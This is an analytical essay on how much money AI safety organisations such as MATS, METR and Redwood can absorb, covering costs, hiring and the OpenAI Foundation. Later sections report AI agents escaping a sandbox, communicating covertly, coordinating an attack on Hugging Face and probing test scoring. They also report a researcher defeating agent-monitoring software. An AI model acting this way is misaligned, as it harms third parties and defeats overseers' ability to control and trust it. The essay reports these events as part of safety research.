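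The Alignment Project's growth is a rough test of whether money limited the number of good projects it could fund. At £450,000 each, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects and the additional £12 million for about 27 more. OpenAI said its contribution increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. If the reviewers kept to one standard throughout, nearly half of the winners were good projects that the original budget could not have funded. They may instead have relaxed the standard as the money grew, or some of the £12 million may have gone to something else. Comparing the reviewers' scores for the 33rd and 60th projects would help settle this.

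Funding the 41 shortlisted proposals that failed would have cost another £18 million at the average award. Some of them were probably good, since they had passed the first assessment and the applicants had received help. The estimate for the remaining 700 is much less certain, but if one in ten met the bar, they would have absorbed about £32 million more. The success of the Future Fund's quick first reading suggests a low figure, though an institute that wants ideas from unfamiliar fields may be more likely to miss a good one.

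Even if the AI Security Institute had funded all 800 applications at the average award, regardless of quality, it would have spent about £360 million ($480 million), less than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone is more than four times the call's £27 million total. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was the institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began.

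This comparison is slightly unfair to open calls, because the funder's terms limit what applicants request. Someone who could usefully spend £5 million had no reason to ask for it from a fund with a ceiling of £1 million. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes an earlier programme that capped each award at £200,000, so its 20 awards could not have totalled more than £4 million however good the applicants were.

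Other features of open calls exaggerate demand. A 300-word form takes little effort, and Coefficient encouraged people to submit one even if they were unsure they would accept a grant. It also let applicants submit several and pointed them to other funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute. Sensible applicants will therefore send similar ideas to several places, as American scientists did when NIH grants became scarce, so adding up applications across calls counts those ideas more than once.

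Adding up the successful applicants has the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's backers in 2025. Counting each funder's grantees separately would count FAR.AI three times. A better estimate would start with a list of distinct teams and record the largest budget each could use well, whichever funder paid.

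### Why universities absorb research money slowly

Many university researchers can respond to a call because they already have jobs, laboratories and students. But they need more time to spend a sudden increase in funding than an independent research organisation, which can hire whenever it finds someone suitable.

American universities usually admit doctoral students once a year, with applications in the winter for a start the following autumn. A professor who applied to Coefficient in April 2025 might have received a decision that July, after departments had filled their places for the autumn. A student recruited in the next cycle would start around September 2026. Coefficient's project grants typically lasted between six months and two years, so even a two-year grant that began in July 2025 would have only ten months left when the student arrived. An American doctorate usually takes five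 years or more, so the professor would need a renewal from Coefficient or other money to fund the remaining years.

Existing students can begin sooner, but they have courses to take, classes to teach and theses to finish. A third-year student who moves to AI safety may have to abandon work that was close to publication. Students also need future employers to value their research, so they have reason to prefer topics that an ordinary computer science department recognises. A grant can sometimes free students and professors from teaching, but it cannot do much to increase the number of students one professor can supervise well.

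Professors can hire postdocs and engineers faster than they can take on students, but they compete with companies that pay far more, and university pay scales may stop them from using a large grant to raise their offers. Coefficient also offered start-up money for new academic laboratories, which could add supervisors, but that money depends on a university offering the researcher a post. Coefficient invited applications from people who might join a company instead, so some start-up grants could be approved and never used.

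Part of each university grant goes on overheads, the university's charge for buildings, administration and other shared costs. If a university adds 50 per cent to the direct cost of research, a grant of $600,000 pays for $400,000 of research. At 15 per cent, it pays for about $522,000. A funder that limits overheads gets more research for its money, but the university may have to cover the difference or may refuse the grant. Higher overheads let a university take more money without adding researchers, so the total it spends can overstate how much additional research it can do.

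Money can only partly overcome researchers' limited access to models. A grant can pay for queries to a commercial model, which is enough for many experiments on misbehaviour. Research on a model's internal workings requires its parameters, which academics can get only if the developer publishes them. Grants also buy only modest amounts of computing. The Alignment Project's £5 million in cloud credits would come to about £83,000 per project if divided equally among 60 projects. That is enough for many experiments on existing models but far too little to train a frontier model.

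Longer grants would solve some of these problems. With five years of secure funding, a professor could admit a student and let that student choose a difficult problem. But the funder would have to commit more money at the start and wait longer to see whether the research was good. A donor who expects the most dangerous systems within a few years will find that hard to accept, and will tend to prefer university projects that existing staff can begin at once. There are fewer of these projects than one would expect from the number of interested professors.

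## Training programmes: turning money into researchers

When researchers are scarce, donors can pay to train more of them. Bergal (2026) reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that her team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on catastrophic risks, mainly from AI. One of the team's biggest grantees is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), which describes itself as the largest AI safety research fellowship. MATS began as a pilot with about five participants, and in 2026 it planned to run three cohorts a year.

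### From application to job

MATS had 2,203 applicants for Summer 2026, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, its unsigned analysis of the programme's application records. MATS used a language model to reject about a tenth of them as clearly unsuitable and to score the rest on research experience, technical ability and soft skills. That left 804 people who could apply to particular mentors. The mentors invited 519 of them to an interview or work test and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers, equal to 5.7 per cent of all applicants.

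Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, one large group of mentors assigns projects after a session hosted by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere propose them. The fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. Each fellow gets at least an hour a week with a mentor. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly to help with planning and obstacles.

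Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in January 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that about three-quarters of MATS fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The extension gives fellows time to finish a paper and employers longer to judge them. MATS followed up the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension and found that 75 per cent had published results in some form and 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety within five months of leaving.

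### What a place costs

| Cohort | Applications | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2023–24 | – | 63 | 20 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | about 80 planned | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 57 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 | 100 |

Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, applications to MATS rose by 52 per cent and places by 22 per cent. The application figures come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, which counts seven duplicates in 2026. The number of mentors has grown fastest. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists more than four fellows for each mentor, while the 2026 cohort had almost one mentor for each fellow.

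Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800. At that price, three cohorts of 120 would cost about $14.7 million a year. MATS's full budget must be larger, because it also covers fixed costs and extensions. Even so, the $150 million that Bergal's team gave away in 2025 would have paid for almost 3,700 additional places. Money is therefore unlikely to be what limits each cohort to 120 people.

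The cost per fellow is also rising. MATS offered Summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and up to $12,000 of computing. For Winter 2027, it raised these to $19,200 and $24,000, and according to its announcement, technical fellows can receive up to $16,000 of computing a month, or about $48,000 over the programme. If the $40,800 included the earlier allowances in full and nothing else has changed, a Winter 2027 place would cost $57,000, or as much as $81,000 on a technical track. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that most fellows spend nowhere near their computing allowance, so the real increase is probably smaller. Higher stipends may attract better applicants, but they also let the programme absorb more money without training more people.

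### Who counts towards the 80 per cent

MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, a figure Coefficient Giving cites. Kidd limited the claim in writing to people who finished before 2025, but in his Cognitive Revolution interview he applied it to all 446 former fellows. He also spoke of permanent jobs in the interview, then explained that some of the fellows were independent researchers living on grants. By November 2026 MATS was reporting 75 per cent for everyone who finished before 2026. The figure may be lower only because recent fellows are still looking for work, but a tighter job market could also explain it.

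Whether a donor counts independent researchers makes a large difference to the total. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS found that 49 per cent of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research on their own. Including the second group raises the share to 78 per cent. Some independent researchers do excellent work, while others are independent only because they have not found an employer. Many also depend on the same few funders who paid for their training.

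Surveys of alumni tend to overstate a programme's success, because people with good news are more likely to reply. Little more than a quarter of MATS alumni, 123 people, answered its survey in the third quarter of 2025. However, an outsider who looked up more than 600 former fellows of nine programmes, including 218 from MATS, found a similar share working in AI safety. He worked quickly and judged by eye who counted as working in the field, so his result is only rough support, but it does not depend on who answered a survey.

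The 80 per cent includes alumni who work on the labs' own safety teams, which is its biggest problem for donors who want more research outside the labs. MATS pairs many fellows with mentors at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and it tells applicants that fellows in its largest group of projects often go on to Anthropic or OpenAI, as well as Redwood. Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. Neither he nor the outsider said what share of alumni work on the labs' teams, so any estimate of how many stay outside the labs must rely on an assumed share.

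More is known about alumni who leave safety for capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful. Only three people reported doing this in the 2024 survey. MATS later estimated that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If 80 per cent work in safety, then 10 per cent, or about 45 of the 446, work in capabilities. The outsider estimated that only about 4.5 per cent of fellows from all nine programmes were working at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

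### Who would have entered anyway

Apollo Research is MATS's best-known success. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, told Bergal that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Hobbhahn himself would probably have entered the field anyway, since he received a book about superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015, studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, and was doing safety research on a grant before he joined MATS in 2023. MATS gave him time to develop his plan and a place to find his first colleagues, which may have mattered more than an introduction to the field.

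A 2023 survey by Bergal's team gives broader evidence on career choices. Of 329 people doing or likely to do important work on catastrophic risks, 60 per cent listed a programme or organisation that her team funded as one of their four main influences. A quarter listed a university group and a fifth listed the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Only six people listed MATS, but it was very new at the time, and the survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022. Some respondents came through the programmes that the survey was meant to assess, and all knew that a funder of those programmes was running it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that the field would have grown much less without such programmes, but it uses what appears to be the same survey, so it is not independent support.

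Kidd has argued that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with many AI safety organisations and hope that a potential mentor answered their emails. That is plausible for many of them, and MATS would then be valuable for getting people into the field sooner, even if most would have entered it eventually. But counting every alumnus in the field as a gain would overstate what the money achieved.

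Another doubt is that some of the benefits MATS alumni report may do little for the field as a whole. In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills benefit the whole field, but a stronger résumé mainly moves its owner ahead of other applicants. If an organisation has one vacancy and two competent candidates, the field gains only what the better candidate would add over the other.

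If a place costs *c*, a share *r* of fellows work in the field afterwards, and a share *a* of those would not otherwise have done so, then each additional researcher costs *c*/(*ra*). At $40,800 a place, with 75 per cent of fellows working in the field afterwards, the cost is $54,400 if none of them would have entered without MATS, $109,000 if half would have, and $272,000 if four in five would have. All three are far below Myers's $4 million for partly redirecting an established biomedical scientist. MATS mostly trains people who have spent few years in another subject and have already decided to try AI safety.

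MATS could estimate *a* better by following the careers of the 63 people on its Summer 2026 waiting list. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in, but not how well they performed. Many people on the waiting list are therefore probably about as capable as the fellows who narrowly got in. If 70 per cent of the waiting list were working in AI safety by 2028, compared with 75 per cent of the fellows, the programme would have done little to bring people into the field, though it might still have made them better researchers.

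### Mentors are easier to find than managers

More people want to mentor MATS fellows than MATS can use. For Winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. MATS's *Summer 2025* records 115 prospective mentors for a programme that used 57. Not all of them would have been good, and MATS asks experts to judge their research directions before choosing. Still, the field has plenty of people willing to spend an hour a week for three months mentoring a beginner.

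Managing an employee takes far more time than mentoring a trainee. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who described a shortage of senior people who could supervise junior staff. Each supervisor can manage only a few people well, so organisations mostly hire researchers who need little guidance. A vacancy can therefore stay open even when money is available and hundreds of people apply. Some large organisations could also have taken on more staff, but their own headcount limits prevented it.

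Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that fast-growing organisations make the same calculation, asking whether a recruit is good enough to justify the management time and can soon supervise others. He said that organisations with between 10 and 30 staff most want people who can manage researchers and have research experience themselves. MATS has an interest in this diagnosis because it trains researchers. But the interviewees also criticised its programme, telling MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who performs well only under close supervision. Some wanted longer assessments, while others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

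A good training programme can temporarily worsen the shortage of supervisors, because every fellow who joins an organisation as a junior researcher takes up some of a manager's time and does not supervise anyone for the first few years.

### How many project leaders $10 million might produce

The following estimate starts with a cohort the size of the Summer 2026 one and follows it until some members can lead projects outside the frontier labs. It combines MATS's reported figures with several assumptions.

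| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 120 | Summer 2026 cohort |
| Cost of main programme | $4.9m | Kidd's $40,800 each |
| Cost of extensions | $5.4m | 75% continue, as Kidd reports; assumed cost of $60,000 each |
| Working in AI safety | 90 | MATS's latest 75% |
| Working outside the frontier labs | 60 | assumption: two-thirds of the 90 |
| Become project leaders | 15 | assumption: a quarter of the 60 |
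| Year they begin to lead | 2030 | assumption: four years after starting |

On these assumptions, $10.3 million yields 15 leaders in 2030, at about $690,000 each. If half of them would have become leaders without MATS, each additional leader costs about $1.4 million. These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only a third of those in safety stay outside the labs and one in eight of them becomes a leader, the cohort yields fewer than four leaders, at about $2.7 million each. If five-sixths stay outside and two in five become leaders, it yields 30.

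MATS reports that 10 per cent of its earlier alumni have founded AI safety organisations or teams. At that rate, a cohort of 120 would produce 12 founders. That makes 15 leaders look reasonable, since people can lead a project without founding anything. But the earlier alumni entered a smaller field with more obvious gaps, and some of their teams may be inside labs.

The estimate also shows why large cohorts are hard to place. If we also assume that one manager can supervise four newcomers, the 60 people who stay outside the labs need 15 managers immediately, but the cohort produces its own 15 leaders only in 2030. Three such cohorts a year would send 720 newcomers to outside organisations over those four years, while only about 860 people now work outside the labs and government. Some newcomers would soon need little supervision, but organisations would still have to grow much faster than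 they have so far.

The trainees also need salaries. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, including overheads, the 60 people outside the labs would cost $12 million a year, more than all of their training. Training programmes can therefore greatly increase how much the field can spend, but donors have to budget for salaries in the years that follow.

### Cheap courses and a lab's own fellowship

BlueDot Impact runs introductory online courses on AI safety and had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. Its students need no housing, stipend or computing budget, so each additional student should cost far less than a MATS fellow. The courses also supply participants to other programmes. MATS recruited its pilot participants from an early version of them, and Kidd still advises people to take one before applying.

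EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* reports BlueDot's finding that 37 per cent of its 2022 students now work full-time in AI safety. That share cannot hold for everyone BlueDot has trained, because it would put about 1,670 former students in a field where the 2025 headcount found only about 1,100 people. The 2022 students were probably more serious about the subject than the later, larger groups. A cheap course can still be worth funding even if only one student in a hundred changes career because of it, but its enrolment figures are a poor guide to how many researchers the field has gained.

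The outsider who checked nine fellowships found that 21.5 per cent of their alumni had done at least one other fellowship. If each programme counts such a person as a success, the programmes' combined total will exceed the number of people who entered the field.

Anthropic runs its own fellowship. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought it accepted about 2 per cent of applicants, a smaller share than MATS, and attributed this to Anthropic's famous name. A lab that pays for its own fellowship can train safety researchers without philanthropic money, but this helps outside organisations less if the lab then hires the best fellows.

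### Does talent follow money?

MATS's growth supports the view that training programmes can turn money into researchers. Its cohorts almost quadrupled in size in four years, applications for the summer programme nearly doubled between 2024 and 2026, and it had more willing mentors than it could use. The quality of fellows does not seem to have fallen. According to MATS, mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in the four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2025–26. Mentors may have compared fellows with others in the same cohort, which would hide a decline, but there is no obvious sign that MATS has run out of capable applicants.

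Jobs have not kept pace with applicants. Kidd estimated that applications to MATS grow by 40 to 70 per cent a year, while the field grows by about 25 per cent. He suspected that employers' high standards and a shortage of founders explain the gap. As in the NIH example, the supply of beginners responds much more to funding than the supply of people who can direct them. If donors fund more fellowships without also helping organisations hire, they risk repeating what happened to the postdocs.

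AI may widen the gap. MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI systems take over routine experiments. They expected the ability to choose the right experiments to become more valuable, and said that experienced engineers already get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code. One reader of Bergal's essay thought that perhaps half of the people who enter the field in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Another replied that most of the impact of people in AI safety does not come from their research. If the first reader is even partly right, a donor should be wary of paying for training that takes many years to produce a leader.

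Bergal replies that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. This is a good reason to keep funding training even if dangerous systems are close, but training newcomers won't supply managers by 2028. To get managers by then, donors can pay experienced people from other fields to move into AI safety. Kidd said MATS was considering a residency of one or two years for senior researchers. Such people bring general research judgement, though they still have to learn which safety problems matter.

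Bergal would go further and move some people out of research. She thinks many of the latest recruits at organisations such as Apollo, METR and Redwood could found or help build training organisations, and would achieve more by doing so. But those employers are already short of people who can run things. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, told her he did not know how many of the recruits could do this, but thought any who could should seriously consider it. He saw MATS and Redwood as following different philosophies of how to increase technical safety research. He thought it very unclear which had worked better, but he now considers MATS at least competitive.

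## METR and Redwood Research: how much one organisation can take

Researchers who finish training programmes need organisations to employ and manage them. Two of the main employers outside the labs are METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies the risks from AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. Both started small and received far more money in 2025 and 2026 than they had before. METR's chief executive now says the organisation is no longer limited by money.

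### METR: $71 million in six months

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists METR's 2024 income and spending from its tax filing. METR had 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and about 35 that summer, according to Business Standard. METR announced its latest fundraising total on August 14.

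| | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.6m raised, $8.2m spent | – |
| April 2026 | – | about 30 |
| August 2026 | about $71m committed in six months | about 35 |

METR left 40 per cent of its 2024 income unspent, which is only weak evidence that it had run out of uses for money. It had started the year with no reserve, since its net assets at the end of the year equalled that year's surplus of $5.4 million, and the surplus would have paid for only about eight months of work. METR also did not announce its first large institutional grant, from TED's Audacious Project, until October.

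The $71 million is harder to spend. It is more than eight times what METR spent in 2024, and about $2 million for each employee. If the commitments cover three years, METR can spend about $24 million a year. At $400,000 per employee, including computing and other costs, that would pay for 59 people. At $600,000 it would pay for 39, and at $800,000 for 30, fewer than METR already has.

Barnes told Business Insider that METR's problem was a shortage of talent. A Chinese account of the same interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), adds that she would ideally make the team many times larger and that METR could already raise the money it needed. She thinks more money could in principle pay for plenty of work, but there aren't enough people to do it.

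In an earlier appeal for donations, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes also called recruitment the main limit, but wrote that fundraising partly constrained hiring, especially because the labs' pay was rising so fast. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender who disputed that Coefficient was short of grantmakers thought METR could make good use of another $10 million. METR raised about seven times that in six months, so the next $10 million probably matters less to it now.

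METR's named supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute, funds that Longview Philanthropy runs for several donors, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR does not name Coefficient Giving, though its list is incomplete. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant was small, at $120,000 plus $428,000 in matching money, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. METR's fundraising suggests a well-known safety organisation can raise tens of millions of dollars without relying mainly on the field's largest funder.

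### Redwood: a few grants from one funder

Redwood Research, founded in 2021, has depended much more on Coefficient. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended four early grants to Redwood totalling $9.4 million. Another $5.3 million followed in June 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research* (2026). Redwood then received the $36 million of November 2025 and more than $70 million in 2026.

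The $36 million is a press figure from Smith, which Stan repeats. Smith does not say how many years the grant covers, but Coefficient's own record would show this. The grant would give Redwood $18 million a year if it covers two years, or $9 million a year if it covers four.

Coefficient seems to pay multi-year grants in equal yearly instalments. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million of general support from Coefficient in October 2026, which is almost exactly a third of Epoch's three-year grant. If Redwood's two recent grants each cover three years and overlap, Coefficient is giving Redwood about $35 million a year, enough to fund nearly 60 people at $600,000 each.

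By committing another $70 million so soon after the $36 million, Coefficient showed only that it expected Redwood to keep growing.

### Hiring and management

METR grew by about five people between April and August 2026, while it was raising most of the $71 million. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, is more positive about recruitment than Barnes was. It describes strong interest from candidates and new researchers from top doctoral programmes. METR also hired an experienced chief operating officer and moved some of its best contractors into permanent jobs, though those contractors add less than the staff count implies because they were already working for METR. The report and Barnes may both be right, since research leaders are much scarcer than applicants.

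By November 2026 METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. The technical staff include Ajeya Cotra, who used to run Coefficient's technical safety grants, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had been chief scientist at Redwood. METR clearly benefits from having them, but the field gains less, because both already worked on AI safety. Adding up what each organisation could absorb therefore overstates the total for the field. If METR and Redwood each have room for 20 more senior researchers, but would fill some of those posts from each other, the field has room for fewer than 40 more.

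If METR doubled to 70 people in a year, at least half of its staff would be in their first year. Training them would fall to experienced researchers, whom METR most needs for urgent investigations. METR's leadership has also changed repeatedly. Emma Abele became executive director in April 2024, when Barnes moved to head of research, and by 2026 Barnes was chief executive and Chris Painter president. Donors can fund a chief operating officer, but a new management team still needs months to learn to work together.

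Secrecy makes growth even harder. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only selected colleagues may see. The system limits leaks, but new employees cannot automatically join whichever project needs help.

METR (2026) reported that someone stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and that attackers began a sustained campaign against its systems in early May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. After the theft, it increased monitoring, put spending alerts on its keys where it could, and required security reviews before researchers publish applications. A charity that holds several labs' secrets has to pay for such measures as it grows, even though they produce no extra research.

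### Paying against the labs

Salaries made up about half of METR's spending in 2024. Its highest-paid named employee received about $244,000 that year. Barnes received about $173,000 from METR and another $76,000 from a related organisation. By August 2026 METR was advertising jobs at up to $503,000. Actual pay for its best researchers may not have doubled, but METR now expects to offer some of them far more.

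The labs' offers also attract people whom a university could once have kept. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. METR's top salaries are well above a professor's but can't match the millions of dollars a year that labs would pay some of the people Coefficient has tried to recruit.

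Within one organisation, as across the field, higher pay for recruits usually means higher pay for existing staff too. If an organisation with 35 people paid an average of $300,000 must offer $400,000 to hire ten more, and raises everyone else's pay to match, its budget grows by $750,000 a year per recruit. Keeping the old salaries would give its experienced staff a reason to leave.

Hashim thinks access may draw outside experts to the labs even more than money does, because the labs have the newest systems and make the most important decisions. If that is right, METR can recruit more easily when labs let its staff study unreleased models.

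### Access that nobody can buy

Computing is the easiest of these limits for a donor to remove. Coefficient gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026. AI companies give METR much of the computing it needs for free, in the form of tokens, the units in which they charge for the use of their models. METR uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, and would have to find money to replace them if the companies stopped supplying them.

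Permission to study unreleased models is much harder to replace. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that companies had let it try out informal tests before they released models, but that it had no formal agreements giving it access. Its future as an auditor depended partly on whether the companies wanted to cooperate, and partly on whether it could hire enough people for audits without neglecting its main aim, developing the science of evaluation.

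By 2026 METR had much better access. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and shared some unpublished information. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small operation without anyone's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents, and managed to disable or fool it with modest effort.

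That work needed skilled people and the consent of four companies. If two of the companies withdrew, METR would have the same salaries to pay but half as many companies to study. Its room for more funding can therefore shrink suddenly, even if it is well run.

Companies can also limit what METR publishes. In November 2026, METR released a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow this down, and the public version also lacks some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. A donor who funds such a study helps METR learn more, but legislators and other researchers see only part of the evidence.

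### Whose money METR will take

METR sometimes has to tell the public that a company's safety claims are wrong, so it restricts who can fund it. *Why donate?* rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" presumably covers employees who give through a donor-advised fund. METR has not taken money from AI companies, and *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments.

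METR used to be less strict. In her earlier appeal, Barnes was open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

METR's published rule does not mention the OpenAI Foundation. But the foundation has a stake in OpenAI and the two have similar boards, so its grants would look much like money from the company. One person who works on AI safety communications says flatly that METR cannot accept them. That is the most natural reading of the rule, although it is based more on the rule's purpose than on its wording.

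The rule has little effect on METR while it can raise money faster than it can hire, but it could matter more later. Manifund forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will supply about 14 per cent of AI safety funding in 2026. Much of the money after that may come from Anthropic's employees, who would gain or lose from METR's findings about their company.

Suppose donors want to spend $100 million on independent testing, and $60 million of it comes from lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation. An organisation with METR's rule can seek only the other $40 million. One without the rule can seek the full $100 million, but may persuade fewer people when it clears a lab of wrongdoing.

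The field as a whole need not lose much funding if lab employees give to groups that never have to judge their employers, and donors without such ties give to METR. This works only if there are enough independent donors. Their money is unusually valuable to an organisation like METR, which can't replace it with a larger cheque from a lab employee.

The rule still allows some ties to the industry. It covers current employees, so a former employee who still owns a lab's shares could apparently give. A lab employee might also put money into a pooled fund whose managers later choose METR, since the employee would not have directed the gift. The free tokens are a subsidy too, because they save METR whatever it would otherwise have spent on them. Barnes acknowledged that such arrangements give METR conflicting incentives. If METR turned down both cash and tokens, it would be more independent, but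 it would need more from the limited group of donors whose money it can take.

### The Hugging Face investigations

OpenAI turned to METR and Redwood after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Business Standard, the agents escaped the isolated environment OpenAI was running them in, found an unauthorised way to communicate and kept up the attack for several days. On July 28 METR published a list of the questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their results.

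OpenAI, METR and Redwood published reports on August 26, less than six weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. According to METR's report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers. Painter submitted written testimony on the incident to the US Senate at the end of September.

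No donor could have created this capability in July, because the investigators had to know how AI agents deceive the people testing them, and OpenAI had to trust them with confidential records. METR had spent years building that knowledge and its relationships with AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report* had already drawn on incidents that companies reported to it privately.

Stan calls Redwood's $36 million "the grant that bought the investigation". Coefficient made that grant only eight months before the attack, after funding Redwood for several years. Some of the money may have paid the investigators' salaries, but much of their expertise must have come from the earlier period, when Redwood was supported by smaller grants totalling less than $15 million. Crediting the whole investigation to the $36 million would understate what those grants contributed.

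A donor can learn even less from the investigation about what the next grant would achieve. Suppose ten people did most of the work and a new grant would pay for ten more. If another serious incident happened soon and the lab opened its records, the larger team could handle two investigations at once. If no incident happened, or the lab chose to investigate alone, the ten recruits would do other research. The donor would then need to judge the value of that research, and the success in August is weak evidence of it.

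The attack made METR and Redwood famous because it fell within their expertise and OpenAI asked them for help. Donors have presumably also paid other groups to prepare for emergencies that never came, and they probably hear less about those groups. If neither METR nor Redwood had existed, OpenAI might have asked a government institute or a security company to investigate. Its report might have been slower or worse, and that difference is the counterfactual impact of the earlier grants.

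The requests that METR and Redwood turn down would be a better guide to the value of expanding the two organisations. Governments, companies and religious groups have asked METR for help testing AI systems, according to 金融界. If METR refuses important work every month because it lacks staff, another capable researcher could be worth a great deal. On Barnes's account, though, METR already has the money to hire that researcher.

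## The OpenAI Foundation: building a grantmaker from almost nothing

METR can raise money faster than it can hire. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar problem as a donor, because it became enormously rich before it had the staff to give much away.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. After it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit did very little. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and that it gave away $7.6 million in 2024. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the 2024 grants included $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute. Another $950,000 went to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more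 capable than people.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI chair Taylor (2025) valued the stake at about $130 billion and said the foundation would get more shares if the company's value reached a certain milestone.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's first tax filing since the change. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, which made it the largest charity in the United States. It made about $41 million in grants that year.

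### A billion dollars in eight months

In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", its term for protecting society from the risks of AI. It gave no timetable. In March 2026 it promised to grant at least $1 billion within a year, for these causes as well as jobs and community programmes. The foundation counts some of the $1 billion towards the $25 billion.

By early December the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It therefore met its target about four months early. The approvals were about 130 times everything it gave away in 2024.

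The main programme announcements account for only part of the billion.

| Programme | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, first round | $50m | 208 community groups ($40.5m in 2025), then others ($9.5m in 2026) |
| Life sciences | $100m | work on diseases such as Alzheimer's |
| Jobs and Economic Futures | $250m | research on sharing the gains from AI |
| AI Resilience | over $130m | not named |
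| People-First AI Fund, second round | $50m | 163 community groups |

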